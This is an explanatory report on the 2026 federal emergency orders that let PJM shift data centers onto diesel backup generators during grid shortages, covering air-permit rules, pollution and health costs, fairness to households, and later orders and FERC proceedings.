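EPA generally allows owners to run backup generators for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Owners may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but usually not to lower their power bills or earn money from the grid.

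An exception for local grid trouble lets a grid operator have the engines run for up to 50 hours a year to prevent an overloaded line or a voltage collapse, as long as the power stays on the site or supports the local network. In May 2025, EPA issued guidance on how data centers could use this exception. The engine maker Cummins describes an EPA interpretation of this kind as a way to simplify using diesels to cut demand on the grid.

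EPA once let emergency engines run for up to 100 hours a year for demand response across a whole region, but a federal appeals court struck down that allowance in 2015. Since then, diesel engines have needed costly upgrades to take part, according to Generac, which sells generators. A generator in PJM's emergency demand response group has a permit that lets it run after an EEA 2, but it generally can't be what EPA calls an emergency engine. This suggests that some of the engines that ran in July were cleaner than the typical data center's.

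The cleaner Tier 4 engines treat their exhaust, usually by injecting a urea solution that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water over a catalyst. According to Generac's *Understanding Demand Response*, they cost 30 to 40 percent more than ordinary diesels. Reliability has been another obstacle. Cummins explains that a fault in the treatment system can stop the generator, a risk data centers have considered unacceptable in emergency equipment. The company sees renewed interest in Tier 4 as demand response becomes mandatory in some places.

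### Permits in Virginia

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality typically issues one permit for all the generators at a data center and caps their combined fuel use or emissions over any 12-month period. A site may therefore have operating hours left under the federal rules but be close to the limit in its state permit.

Virginia has considered relaxing these limits before. In early 2023 the department proposed letting data centers in northern Virginia run their generators when PJM warned of strain on transmission lines. After objections from residents and environmental groups, it narrowed the plan to Loudoun County and then dropped it.

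The July bottleneck was the kind of local problem the federal 50-hour exception covers, so some Virginia data centers might have been able to run legally under EPA's rules without the backup order. Each would still have needed an instruction from the grid operator and would have had to stay within the limits in its state permit. A direction from PJM under the backup order would have shielded them from both federal and state limits.

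### Air quality around Washington and Baltimore

Pennsylvania DEP issued a Code Orange ozone alert for the Philadelphia area for July 2, meaning forecasters expected air unhealthy for children, older adults and people with lung disease. Maryland issued one for Baltimore and Annapolis at 4:40 p.m. on July 1, according to WeatherBug's *AIR QUALITY ALERT IS IN EFFECT FOR THURSDAY JULY 2 2026* (2026). PJM did not call on any customers' generators until the next day, so the alerts can't be evidence that generators had polluted the air.

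The Maryland Department of the Environment has published preliminary counts of the days in all of July when the air quality index passed 100, the Code Orange threshold. *Baltimore, July 2026* (2026) lists four days for ozone and three for fine particles. *Washington DC, July 2026* (2026) lists two days for each pollutant, with one day on both lists, so Washington had three such days in all.

Those monthly totals don't show that July 2 or July 3 was among the bad days. Pilsbury (2026) reported on July 17, in *Dangerous air grips Maryland as wildfire smoke reaches near record levels*, that smoke from Canadian wildfires had covered the region and given Maryland some of its worst air in recent memory. If July 17 was one of Washington's three bad days, only two fell on other dates in July.

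The heat wave's most severe air quality alerts were for the holiday weekend. Washington was under a Code Purple alert, for very unhealthy air, on July 4, according to WeatherBug's *AIR QUALITY ALERT IS IN EFFECT FOR SATURDAY JULY 4 2026* (2026). WeatherBug's *AQI Alerts for Beltsville, MD* (2026) shows a Code Red alert for the Maryland suburbs on July 5. Fireworks are a more likely cause than backup generators, since PJM called no demand response on either day.

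Even a few hours of diesel exhaust could affect whether the Washington area meets the federal ozone standard. The area had 51 bad-air days in 2005 by the current standard, but seven in 2024 and five in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments' *2025 ozone data shows continued progress in regional air quality* (2025). In October 2026 the council announced that the region officially met the 2015 federal ozone standard.

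Compliance with the ozone standard depends on a three-year average of each year's fourth-highest daily ozone level (Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, 2022). In a year with only five high-ozone days, the fourth-highest level is close to the limit. Emissions that barely change the annual total can therefore substantially affect compliance if they occur on one of those days, and grid emergencies tend to occur on the same hot afternoons.

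### Estimates of the health cost

The best-known estimate of the health cost of data centers' generators comes from Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*. They collected the emission limits in Virginia data centers' permits and assumed the generators emitted 10 percent of what the permits allowed. They then used COBRA, an EPA screening model that estimates how emissions in one county change air quality in others and puts a dollar value on the resulting deaths and illnesses. They estimated a public health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year, spread over several states.

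The estimate depends largely on the 10 percent assumption. If the generators emitted all that their permits allow, the cost would be about $2.2 billion to $3 billion. But the engines run mostly for tests, and Virginia's legislative audit commission, which had access to the state's records, reported in 2024 that those at northern Virginia data centers emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed. Scaling the study's result to that level gives a cost of roughly $150 million to $210 million.

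The estimate can't be converted into a cost for one evening in July. COBRA uses annual emissions and average weather, so it doesn't capture hot, still afternoons when ozone forms quickly. The dollar total is also sensitive to assumptions about how dangerous low levels of pollution are, because most of it comes from the value the model assigns to a small number of early deaths.

### The objection to the order and the replies

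The Center for Progressive Reform objected before Wright signed the backup order. It pointed out that most of the generators would be Tier 2 diesels, which could run without the time limits and protections that federal and state regulators normally require. It also noted that Maryland exempts backup generators from the fuller review required of power plants, partly because the state expects them to run rarely. The group argued that states with such exemptions may need to reconsider them if emergency orders become routine.

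The order on backup generators had no cap on running hours, but it was due to expire after 72 hours. A generator tested for an hour each month runs for 12 hours a year, so a three-hour emergency would increase its annual running time by a quarter. Owners can spread their tests over many days and avoid smoggy ones, but an emergency would start all the generators together on a day when the air was probably already bad.

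The Energy Department responds that backup generation "can prevent avoidable blackouts, thereby saving lives", as quoted in *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*, a May news article reposted by Three Mile Island Alert. In the June 29 request for the permit-limit order, Bryson warned that homes, hospitals and water treatment plants might lose power without it.

The forecast heat index in Maryland that week was as high as 115°F (Hille 2026, *A heat wave is coming to Maryland*). In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk in the United States*, Stone and colleagues (2023) modeled citywide blackouts during heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix and found that losing power more than doubled the estimated rate of heat deaths. But they assumed outages lasting days, whereas PJM would have tried to rotate much shorter cuts among neighborhoods.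 Those would be far less deadly, though still dangerous for someone who depends on an air conditioner or a medical device.

Defenders of the order can also point out that an uncontrolled blackout would start far more diesels than PJM would. The line fault in Dominion's zone on July 22 sent about 3,800 MW of load to backup power at once. If all of it had run on Tier 2 diesels for an hour, they could have emitted about 27 tons of nitrogen oxides, more than 1,000 MW of them would emit in three hours. The controlled, rotating cuts that PJM would have ordered next would probably have produced less pollution than running the data centers' diesels, because utilities try to spare hospitals and most households have no generator. In that situation, the case for the order depends on protecting people from the heat.

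None of these replies addresses the center's larger worry, that the region will come to depend on dirty engines every summer. Cleaner engines would remove much of the conflict. Tier 4 generators would emit about 2 tons of nitrogen oxides over the same three hours instead of 21, but data centers would have to pay more for them and trust the exhaust controls not to fail during an outage.

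## Whether data centers were put ahead of households

The order would have put households ahead of data centers in a severe shortage, because PJM could have made data centers switch to backup generators before utilities cut off homes. PJM never used that authority, so data centers could still draw grid power on the evenings of July 2 and 3. PJM's plan also calls for asking the public to save power before making data centers switch. Critics have a stronger case about what households pay for data-center growth, which the order did not address.

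### The charge that data centers came first

The case against the order begins with the two evenings when PJM declared an EEA 2. Nobody required a data center to use less power unless it had signed a contract to do so, while wholesale prices rose sharply and people living near data centers faced the prospect of diesel exhaust. Under Attachment O, PJM asks the public to use less power several steps before it orders data centers to switch to their generators. Even then, the data centers would keep computing, and federal law would excuse them from their pollution limits.

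Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued during the heat wave that residents near data centers were being asked for "sacrifices in the form of cost, comfort, and potentially safety". Its main example was Henrico County, Virginia, which has 37 data centers. The county manager, John Vithoulkas, had told thousands of employees that the electricity rate for government and school buildings would rise 25 percent on July 1, adding about $5 million to the year's costs. He asked them to turn off lights and computers and adjust their blinds.

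*Energy Secretary Authorizes Diesel Generator Use* (Prior, 2026) quotes a Virginia resident as saying, "Either our lights go out or we get to breathe in this pollution."

The bluntest version of this claim was the headline of Kenney's July 7 article for the technology site BGR, which ended "But Data Centers Get Priority". In the article itself, Kenney gives nearly the opposite account, explaining that data centers would have to rely on backup power in the hope that this would "ease the strain on the grid for residents". Kenney also objects to "dedicated power" going to "largely unnecessary services", but the order sent data centers no power. They would have been made to leave the grid first and use their own generators, and the grid power they gave up would have gone to other customers.

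The evidence that the public had to save power for data centers' sake is also weaker than it looks. Vithoulkas was trying to control a budget. Maryland utilities suggested setting thermostats to 78°F, running appliances later in the day and cooking outdoors, but presented these steps as ways to lower bills, according to Royal Examiner's *PJM Gets Green Light to Push Data Centers Onto Back-Up Power*. On July 2, PJM told utilities in three zones to consider asking the public to conserve. The appeals that Storrow reported came from grid operators in New York and New England, outside PJM's territory.

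New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, asked residents to set their air conditioners between 75 and 78°F. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, she also said her team was making sure that large consumers that could switch to other fuels had done so. If PJM's plan had likewise put data centers' generators ahead of public appeals, its critics would have had less to complain about.

Some of the reported pollution was unrelated to the backup order. After describing the order, Common Dreams reports that residents of Lowell, Massachusetts, stayed indoors to avoid a data center's diesel fumes. Lowell is on New England's grid, where PJM has no authority.

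EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026), a copy of a Business Insider report, describes a more relevant case within PJM's territory, in which diesel generators ran at a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn on July 3. PJM had called on demand response that day and had not used the backup order, so the generators were most likely running under a paid contract. If so, the neighbors' complaint about smoke would be just as valid, but the data center would have been reducing its use of the grid rather than getting special access to it.

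### The case that households came first

In the June 27 request, Bryson wrote that the aim was to avoid "residential load shed". PJM also said publicly that data centers would use backup generation "if necessary to avoid outages for residential and other customers" (Beasley, 2026, *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues*). In an earlier strategy quoted by WCCS Radio, PJM had called it "reasonable" for data centers to switch to their generators or cut their demand to prevent a larger outage.

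Some journalists also read the order this way. Hale's full headline for TechRadar, published four days before BGR's, ended "to free up power for AC usage". In January, Bloomberg Government's *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power* (2026) said the first such orders effectively let operators divert power from industrial customers to households and the rest of the grid.

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, called the orders "probably a win-win" (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). Running generators may cost data centers money, but it would help prevent outages and the bad publicity that would follow.

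However, data centers came first only among compulsory cuts, which ranked after demand response and public appeals. Households were asked earlier, but this did not put them in a worse position than data centers, because they could decline to sign a demand response contract or ignore a public appeal, while a data center had no right to refuse an order to switch to backup generators.

PJM could not have called on data centers' backup generators first, because the Department of Energy limited the backup order to the period just before or during an EEA 3. That limit also reduced pollution. In August, PJM proposed requiring new large loads that had not secured enough capacity to cut their use before it called on existing pre-emergency demand response, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

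### An invented 1,000 MW shortage

Suppose PJM has run every available power plant and called on all its demand response, but is still 1,000 MW short for three hours. It is holding voltage reduction in reserve. In this invented example, each home uses 2.5 kilowatts, so 1,000 MW supplies 400,000 homes, and utilities rotate any power cuts every hour. Diesel generators burn 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, at $4 a gallon.

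| | No backup order | Order used, and 1,000 MW switches | Order used, but only 600 MW switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grid but keeps its power | Nobody | 1,000 MW of data centers | 600 MW of data centers |
| Loses service | 400,000 homes at a time | Nobody | 160,000 homes at a time |
| Homes affected over three hours | 1.2 million, for an hour each | None | 480,000, for an hour each |
| Data centers' fuel bill | None | $840,000 | $504,000 |
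| Other costs | Heat, spoiled food and lost business | Generator wear, and exhaust for people nearby | Some of both |

The number of homes is somewhat too high because the same local circuits also serve shops and offices. Without the order, utilities might also cut off a few data centers, whose generators would then start automatically.

The order favors households in this example because data centers bear the burden of switching to backup generators so that homes can keep their air conditioning. Without the order, households would lose power while data centers stayed on the grid. As the third case shows, the benefit depends on how many data centers can switch in time.

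The fuel bill may overstate what data centers would lose. Diesel power costs $280 per megawatt-hour in the example, while real-time power in Dominion's zone averaged $467 from July 1 to 3. A data center that bought all its power at the real-time price would have saved money by running its generators, but one with a fixed-price contract would probably have paid more than usual.

Critics are right that the order protects computing as well as homes, because data centers keep operating in all three cases. Making them pause some of their work would also free up 1,000 MW, without the diesel exhaust, though it could be expensive for the data centers and their customers. The order covers only backup generation, and section 202(c) does not clearly let the Energy Secretary order anyone to use less power.

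### Large loads that the order would miss

A factory or cryptocurrency mine without backup generators would stay on the grid under the backup order until utilities began cutting off customers, however much power it used. Under Attachment O, PJM can count only on large loads "capable of being operated on back-up generation" within 15 minutes, so a site with slow or unreliable generators could also stay on the grid.

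The burden would therefore fall on companies that had invested in good backup systems. It is unlikely to discourage data centers from buying generators, because an unexpected outage would cost them far more than a few hours of diesel. But a factory that could safely shut down in a blackout might reasonably decide that owning generators was not worth the obligation.

The 50 MW threshold in PJM's request also treats data centers of nearly the same size differently. If PJM had applied it strictly, a 51 MW data center would have had to switch to its backup generators while a 49 MW one next door stayed on the grid. Ten exempt sites of 49 MW would together draw almost half as much power as the shortage in the example. A cutoff still makes practical sense, because utilities can reach a few very large customers in 15 minutes more easily than hundreds of smaller ones.

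PJM's August proposal broadens the definition by adding up a site's demand across all its connections within a one-mile radius, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. A campus could no longer fall below 50 MW just because it received power at two points.

### Why some customers are paid and others commanded

In its January notice to data centers, PJM called the first backup order "a requirement" and quoted the order's assurance that "Rate recovery is available". That phrase fits a utility, which can ask FERC to let it charge customers more. A data center that sells no electricity usually has no rates to raise, so it would have to agree on payment with the other parties or ask the government to set it.

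Both ways of covering the fuel cost would be open to objection. If PJM spread it across all its customers, households would help pay data centers to leave a grid that data centers had helped to strain. Making data centers pay for their own fuel would charge them for an emergency that generator failures and transmission limits had also helped to cause. The amount is small, though, at $840 in the example for each megawatt that switches to backup generators.

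Demand response pays far more. At 2026/27 capacity prices, one megawatt of credited capacity earns about $120,000 a year, before the curtailment service provider takes its share. The customer can earn this even in a mild summer when PJM never calls on it to reduce demand.

The difference is reasonable because demand response customers commit in advance, PJM relies on that commitment when buying capacity, and the providers face tests and penalties. A data center covered only by the backup order has made no such commitment, and PJM does not count its generators as capacity. Households likewise get no standing payment for the possibility that a utility will cut off their power.

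The difference is harder to defend for data centers that want to sign up for paid demand response but can't because federal air rules generally exclude ordinary emergency diesels. Under the backup order, PJM could have ordered those same engines to run. An owner could qualify by installing cleaner but more expensive engines, which would also benefit people living nearby.

### The industry's position

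The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, did not oppose the order in the statement Prior quotes. Its vice president of energy, Aaron Tinjum, said data centers would use backup power "if directed and where appropriate". The words "where appropriate" leave some room for disagreement, because a direction under the order would have been compulsory.

The coalition has been less willing to accept permanent obligations. In August 2025, PJM proposed a class of new large loads that would not have to buy capacity but would lose power before other large customers in an emergency. The coalition was among the plan's critics, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. The Center for Progressive Reform observed that by June 2026 the industry and Virginia's utility regulator wanted to lead on voluntary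 arrangements instead and to keep backup generation as an option. Data centers seem willing to help in a rare emergency but reluctant to accept a standing obligation to lose power first.

They have practical reasons for caution, because a site's generators can fail and a mass switch to backup power can disturb the grid. According to PJM, 2,970 MW of data centers moved to backup power after the July 22 line fault in northern Virginia, voltage rose, and another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM would therefore need to move large amounts of load in a controlled way, which is difficult with a 15-minute deadline.

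Fuel is a smaller problem for a single evening. Three hours would use an eighth of a tank that holds a day's fuel. It would be a bigger concern if PJM called on owners several days in a row, or if a storm cut off the grid before they could refill. There is no consensus on how much backup a data center needs, BloombergNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha said in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*, a repost of a 2025 article. Some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours of on-site backup generation because of changing rules in Texas.

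Many data centers rent space to other companies, and a landlord may have promised tenants grid power, with generators held in reserve for an outage. If PJM orders a switch to generators and one fails, the landlord and tenant could disagree over who pays for the damage. Gibson Dunn expected tougher negotiations, but these are less useful to companies that signed leases before the first orders in January. The firm also expected developers to check possible sites for transmission and generation limits.

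### Residents' groups, states and utilities

The groups that objected on residents' behalf focused on air pollution, not on who would lose power first. MyChesCo's *PJM Data Center Waiver Raises Health Concerns in Heat Wave* reports that PennEnvironment Research & Policy Center opposed what it called a waiver of pollution limits because of the possible health effects. The Center for Progressive Reform objected mainly to diesel exhaust. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that in January Energy Secretary Wright had already played down pollution from the generators.

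Virginia state delegate John McAuliff wanted residents to know when the backup generators were running. After the January order, he proposed a bill that would require notice to the state's environmental regulator and air monitoring in the area. "Right now, there's no one telling you," he said, according to Inside Climate News. Public notice would let neighbors avoid the smoke and give researchers better data, but it would not settle who should leave the grid first.

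States also have a role in carrying out the orders because they regulate the companies that deliver and sell power to data centers. PJM acknowledged in January that it would need to coordinate more closely with the states, especially where its new procedure had to fit state-regulated emergency plans. PJM (2026) lists a conference call with the states among its preparations for the July heat wave.

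Utilities and other PJM members had largely accepted the procedure by then. PJM's Operating Committee approved the changes to Manual 13 on June 4 with 12 objections and no abstentions, according to PJM's *Minutes* (2026). The minutes do not record the reasons for the objections, and because the vote covered the whole annual revision of the manual, some members may have objected to something other than Attachment O.

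### The order and the cost of growth

The disagreement over the order itself is fairly narrow. It concerns how early PJM should move data centers to their backup generators, how much pollution is acceptable, who pays for the fuel, and whether neighbors should get notice. Few critics argue that utilities should cut off homes so that data centers can stay on the grid.

The larger dispute is about who pays for data-center growth. Common Dreams cites a rise of roughly 1,000 percent in capacity prices since 2024, which matches PJM's auction results. The backup order could not have lowered the 2026/27 price, because PJM held that auction long before the heat wave. Henrico County would have faced its higher electricity rate whether or not PJM had switched any data centers to diesel.

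In the backup order, Wright argued that using backup generation would reduce "costs to the American people" by preventing blackouts. In its announcement, the Department of Energy put the national cost of power outages at $44 billion a year, but that figure does not show how much the order might have saved PJM's customers. Avoiding one blackout could be worth a lot to them, but it would not offset a permanent increase in their bills.

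Making data centers pay the full cost of serving them would not settle who should leave the grid first, either. A data center in northern Virginia that paid its full share would still draw power through the same crowded lines. Junbo Zhao, a power systems researcher at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that backup generators were not a long-term solution. He called for more generation, technology to manage congestion, and better coordination between data centers and grid operators.

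Batteries are another option. *Data Centers ordered to use backup power when the grid is challenged*, a forum copy of a July 2 New York Times report, notes that PJM has been slow to add them. California has added many, which is largely why it has gone several years without asking residents and businesses to save power when demand is high.

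## July 14 to December 2026: later orders and rules for large loads

The backup order expired on July 7. Over the next three months the Energy Department issued nine more orders that let grid operators call on customers' backup generators. Four went to PJM, three to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, and two to Duke Energy in the Carolinas. PJM had used none of its four by October 15, the day before the last one expired. In early December, PJM's proposal to make new data centers cut their power use first was apparently still unapproved, and its plan to buy extra supply was waiting for a decision from federal regulators.

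### The second July heat wave

On July 13, Bresler asked for new authority because PJM expected demand of about 162,700 MW on July 15, almost exactly what it had forecast for July 2 in its June request. Wright signed Order No. 202-26-35 the next day. It ran from 11:59 p.m. on July 14 to 11:59 p.m. on July 21 and covered both backup generation and relief from power plants' permit limits. The two had required separate orders in June.

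*July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) gives a preliminary peak of 159,021 MW for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. on July 15, about 3,700 MW below Bresler's forecast. Smoke from fires in Minnesota and Canada settled over the region from July 15 to 17. Temperatures were 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast, which Dajewski attributes largely to the smoke. The smoke also blocked some sunlight, so PJM had trouble forecasting solar output as well as demand.

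PJM declared an EEA 1 for July 15 and again for July 16. PJM's log, which runs to July 28, lists no demand response calls after July 3, no further EEA 2 and no further backup generator warning.

On July 15, PJM served about 159,000 MW without asking any customer to cut back, although as much as 17,707 MW of generation was out of service that week, nearly as much as on July 2. The grid delivered only about 3,200 MW more in the peak hour of July 2, but PJM estimates that without demand response, customers would have used about 9,100 MW more than on July 15.

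PJM did use the permit relief. Plant owners reported that 23 units at 20 plants ran above their limits for a total of 692 hours. These units had a combined capacity of about 5,470 MW, compared with 3,250 MW for the 94 units in early July. Dajewski considered the combined order a success but listed confusion over when the permit relief applied among the week's difficulties. PJM (2026) was still clarifying this on September 3, when it told plant owners that being on the list was not an instruction to run at full output.

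On July 22, about eight hours after the order expired, a line fault in Dominion's zone started data centers' backup generators without direction from PJM.

### The orders through November

The dates below come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), a running list.

| Grid operator | In effect | Trigger | Backup generators used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | July 14–21 | Heat wave | No |
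| SPP | July 20–21 | Heat wave | No use reported |
| SPP | July 26–August 10, including an extension | Heat wave | No use reported |
| PJM | September 1–8 | Heat, plant outages, exports and full lines | No |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 3–8 | Heat wave | No use reported |
| PJM | September 17–18 | Warm weather during maintenance season | No |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 18–21 | Heat wave | No use reported |
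| PJM | October 13–16 | Warm weather during maintenance season | Not by October 15 |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026), published on the evening of July 21, announced an order for SPP, not PJM. The SPP order had taken effect the day before and had about four hours left. PJM's order expired on the night of July 21.

Duke's orders in June and early July covered only permit limits, and the September orders added backup generation. The Congressional Research Service attributes the September orders to two separate heat waves in North and South Carolina. It says it is unclear how much anyone has used backup generators under the year's orders. This is still unclear for SPP and Duke, because a lack of reports doesn't prove that no generator ran.

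Souder (2026), who directs system operations at PJM, wrote on October 15 in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM had not used the authority. Souder counted October's order as PJM's ninth of the year, including the extensions in January and July.

After July 7, the department also issued orders for plants in Guam, renewed its orders for Puerto Rico's grid and for an oil-fired unit in Maryland, and kept renewing the orders that stop old plants from closing. None of these involved backup generators. The department's list of orders, which runs through November 30, shows no backup-generator order after October's.

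### Shortages at much lower demand

PJM's September 1 request came after the emergency had begun. Bryson told Wright that PJM had already declared an EEA 1 for that day and had committed every available power plant. PJM expected demand of about 152,000 MW and had large commitments to export power to hotter regions to the south and west.

Cooler weather in the north of PJM's territory freed up power there, but this worsened congestion because the lines running south could not carry all of it, much as on July 3. PJM called on demand response through the evening, and demand peaked at about 152,800 MW at 5:30 p.m., according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026). That review dates the order from September 2, a day later than the department's list. If the review is right, PJM could not have called on backup generators at the September 1 peak.

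The Congressional Research Service lists only the September 17 order as a response to a "shortage of generation facilities". Demand that day peaked just below 127,000 MW, which would be routine for PJM in July. But plant owners had begun their autumn maintenance, and by September 18 about a fifth of PJM's generating capacity was out of service.

October was more extreme. PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026) gives a forecast peak of only 112,447 MW for October 13, with about 61,000 MW of generation out. Adding demand to outages shows why PJM was worried:

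| Date | Peak demand | Generation out of service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | 162,700 MW | 18,400 MW | 181,100 MW |
| September 1 | 152,800 MW | about 15,000 MW | 167,800 MW |
| September 17 | 127,000 MW | 37,900 MW (September 18) | 164,900 MW |
| October 13 | 112,400 MW (forecast) | 61,000 MW | 173,400 MW |

PJM has about 180,000 MW of capacity, so on October 13 it had a nominal margin of roughly 7,000 MW to cover exports, reserves and the loss of solar power at dusk. The September totals show a larger margin, but they leave out exports and the transmission limits that kept some plants' power from reaching Washington and Virginia.

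Souder reported that more than two-thirds of the October outages were for planned maintenance or construction. PJM had already brought back about 10,000 MW and feared that recalling more would leave plants unprepared for winter. It called on demand response on October 13 and 14 and canceled some exports.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) cites planned outages of plants and lines as reasons for the October order. Planned outages are an awkward basis for an emergency order, because the department's own rules refer to an "unexpected" shortage and the D.C. Circuit had narrowed the emergency power a month earlier. The best defense is that the warm weather was unusual and the outages had to happen sometime. As Dajewski told PJM's members in the September review, "we can't simply defer them indefinitely."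 That defense will weaken if PJM needs an order every spring and autumn.

### How PJM's requests changed

| | June 27 | July 13 | September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between request and requested start | Three days | One day | None |
| Length requested | Three days | Seven days | About a week |
| Definition of large loads | Includes sites of 50 MW or more at each connection | None | None |
| Utilities' role | Lawful actions, including disconnection | Lawful actions | Lawful actions |
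| Trigger | Just before or during a regional or local EEA 3, or a violation of a critical transmission limit | Just before or during an EEA 3 | Just before or during an EEA 3 |
| Relief from plants' permit limits | Separate request on June 29 | Included | Included |

PJM dropped the threshold and the reference to disconnection, which brought its requests closer to what Wright had granted in June. The change probably made little practical difference, because Attachment O still limited PJM to large loads, and "lawful actions" could arguably include opening a circuit.

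The July letter left out the 50 MW figure that Bryson had given in June, so the owner of a 30 MW data center could not tell whether PJM meant to include the site. The shorter lead time also matters, because owners may want to top up fuel and bring in staff before running dozens of generators at once. By September, though, large customers had been through several of these orders and should have known what to prepare for.

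PJM also stopped asking explicitly for authority over local emergencies and transmission limits. But Bryson's September letter describes Attachment O as a way to "manage transmission constraints", so PJM apparently still believed it could use the generators for a problem on a transmission line. As in July, the orders' wording leaves that open to dispute.

### Reviews of the July events

The published reviews come mainly from PJM staff and ReliabilityFirst. They describe the weather, outages, emergency steps and permit relief in some detail, but they don't establish how much customers reduced their load through demand response.

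Curtailment service providers' compliance data were due in mid-September, but PJM does not appear to have published the results by early December.

If customers delivered only two-thirds of the 6,113 MW expected on July 2, PJM should count on about 4,100 MW on a similar day and would have to find another 2,000 MW elsewhere. Data centers' backup generators are one of the few remaining sources.

PJM is also calling on these customers far more often. Souder counts nine days in 2026 and 15 over two years, compared with eight from 2015 through 2024. Some customers who signed up when calls were rare may decide the payments are no longer worth it.

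### Federal cases on connecting large loads

On June 18, FERC opened a case on each regional grid operator it regulates, according to the law firm Blank Rome's note *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). The operators must defend their existing rules for large loads or propose changes.

FERC also ruled that day on co-located loads in PJM's territory, which are data centers built beside power plants. In December 2025 it had told PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service, including non-firm service, which PJM can interrupt when the grid is short of power.

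Suppose a data center draws 500 MW from a power plant next door and has only non-firm service from the grid. If that plant trips at 5 p.m., as some plants did on July 2, PJM can refuse to supply the data center, which then has to cut its use or start its generators. If the data center has firm service, PJM has to find another 500 MW when supply is already tight.

Commissioner Chang worried that co-located data centers might pay too little toward the grid they rely on, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC chose to wait for experience with the new services before considering an extra charge. In June it also told PJM to further revise its rules for these services. The broader case on PJM's large-load rules appears to have had no final decision by early December.

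Howland (2026) reported in July, in *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*, that FERC had set deadlines for reliability standards on how data centers respond to grid disturbances. These standards could reduce the risk of a repeat of July 22, when thousands of megawatts left the grid at once, but they would do little about a shortage like the one on July 2.

### Connect and manage

Under PJM's own proposal, called "connect and manage", PJM would connect a data center before there is enough supply for it, then cut that data center's use first when supply is short. *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability* (Energy Connects) describes the January version, in which data centers could connect faster if they brought their own generation or agreed to use less power in extreme conditions. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data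 center curtailment plans* that PJM's board put forward a curtailment plan in late July.

According to Power Magazine, the August version puts these cuts before pre-emergency demand response. PJM first called on demand response at 11:30 a.m. on July 2. Under the August version, the data centers would have had to make the cuts before then, about six hours before the backup generator warning.

The plan's main benefit is to keep load growth from making a day like July 2 worse. It applies to new loads, so it would not have helped on July 2 and would not affect the data center load already on the system, which Souder puts at about 11,000 MW. If another 3,000 MW of data centers connected without capacity and then left the grid during a repeat of July 2, PJM would be in the same position as it was that day.

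Air rules could also limit these data centers' use of backup generators, because they would be cutting back under PJM's market rules, with no federal emergency order to protect them from their permit limits. On July 2 the first demand response sites to respond had to cut back for eight hours. If PJM curtailed a data center for that long on nine days a year, the data center would need 72 hours of backup power, more than the 50 hours that federal rules allow an ordinary emergency engine for local grid trouble. Its owner would probably need cleaner generators, batteries, or computing work that can wait.

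In October, Souder listed the steps PJM had taken to deal with growth. His list included FERC's conditional approval of the supply procurement but left out connect and manage, which suggests that the curtailment rules were still only a proposal. They apparently had not been approved by early December.

### Buying extra supply

PJM's other plan, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, is a one-time purchase of capacity to fill the gap that its auctions left. PJM filed it with FERC around the start of August. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported PJM's warning that the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers from having costs shifted onto them.

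According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*, FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on how to divide the cost, what happens when a utility or power supplier leaves PJM, and how much collateral suppliers must post. All three issues affect who else would have to pay if PJM paid for new plants and the data centers never opened.

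PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day but postponed the auction, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

PJM filed an amended plan on October 29 and hopes to begin buying on March 1, 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) puts the gap at about 6,800 MW for the year that begins in June 2028, but PJM will recalculate it, and the new figure could be far smaller. Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads and that analysts at Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630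 MW. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so a decision would be due by late December.

On July 2, an extra 6,800 MW would have exceeded all the demand response PJM called on, while an extra 630 MW would have replaced about a tenth of it. A smaller purchase may be enough if some of the planned data centers never open. Location would matter as much as size, because a new plant in Illinois would do little for Virginia once the transmission lines from the west were full. If new data centers use all the added supply, PJM will have no more to spare on a hot evening than it had in 2026.

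### Curtailment under state law

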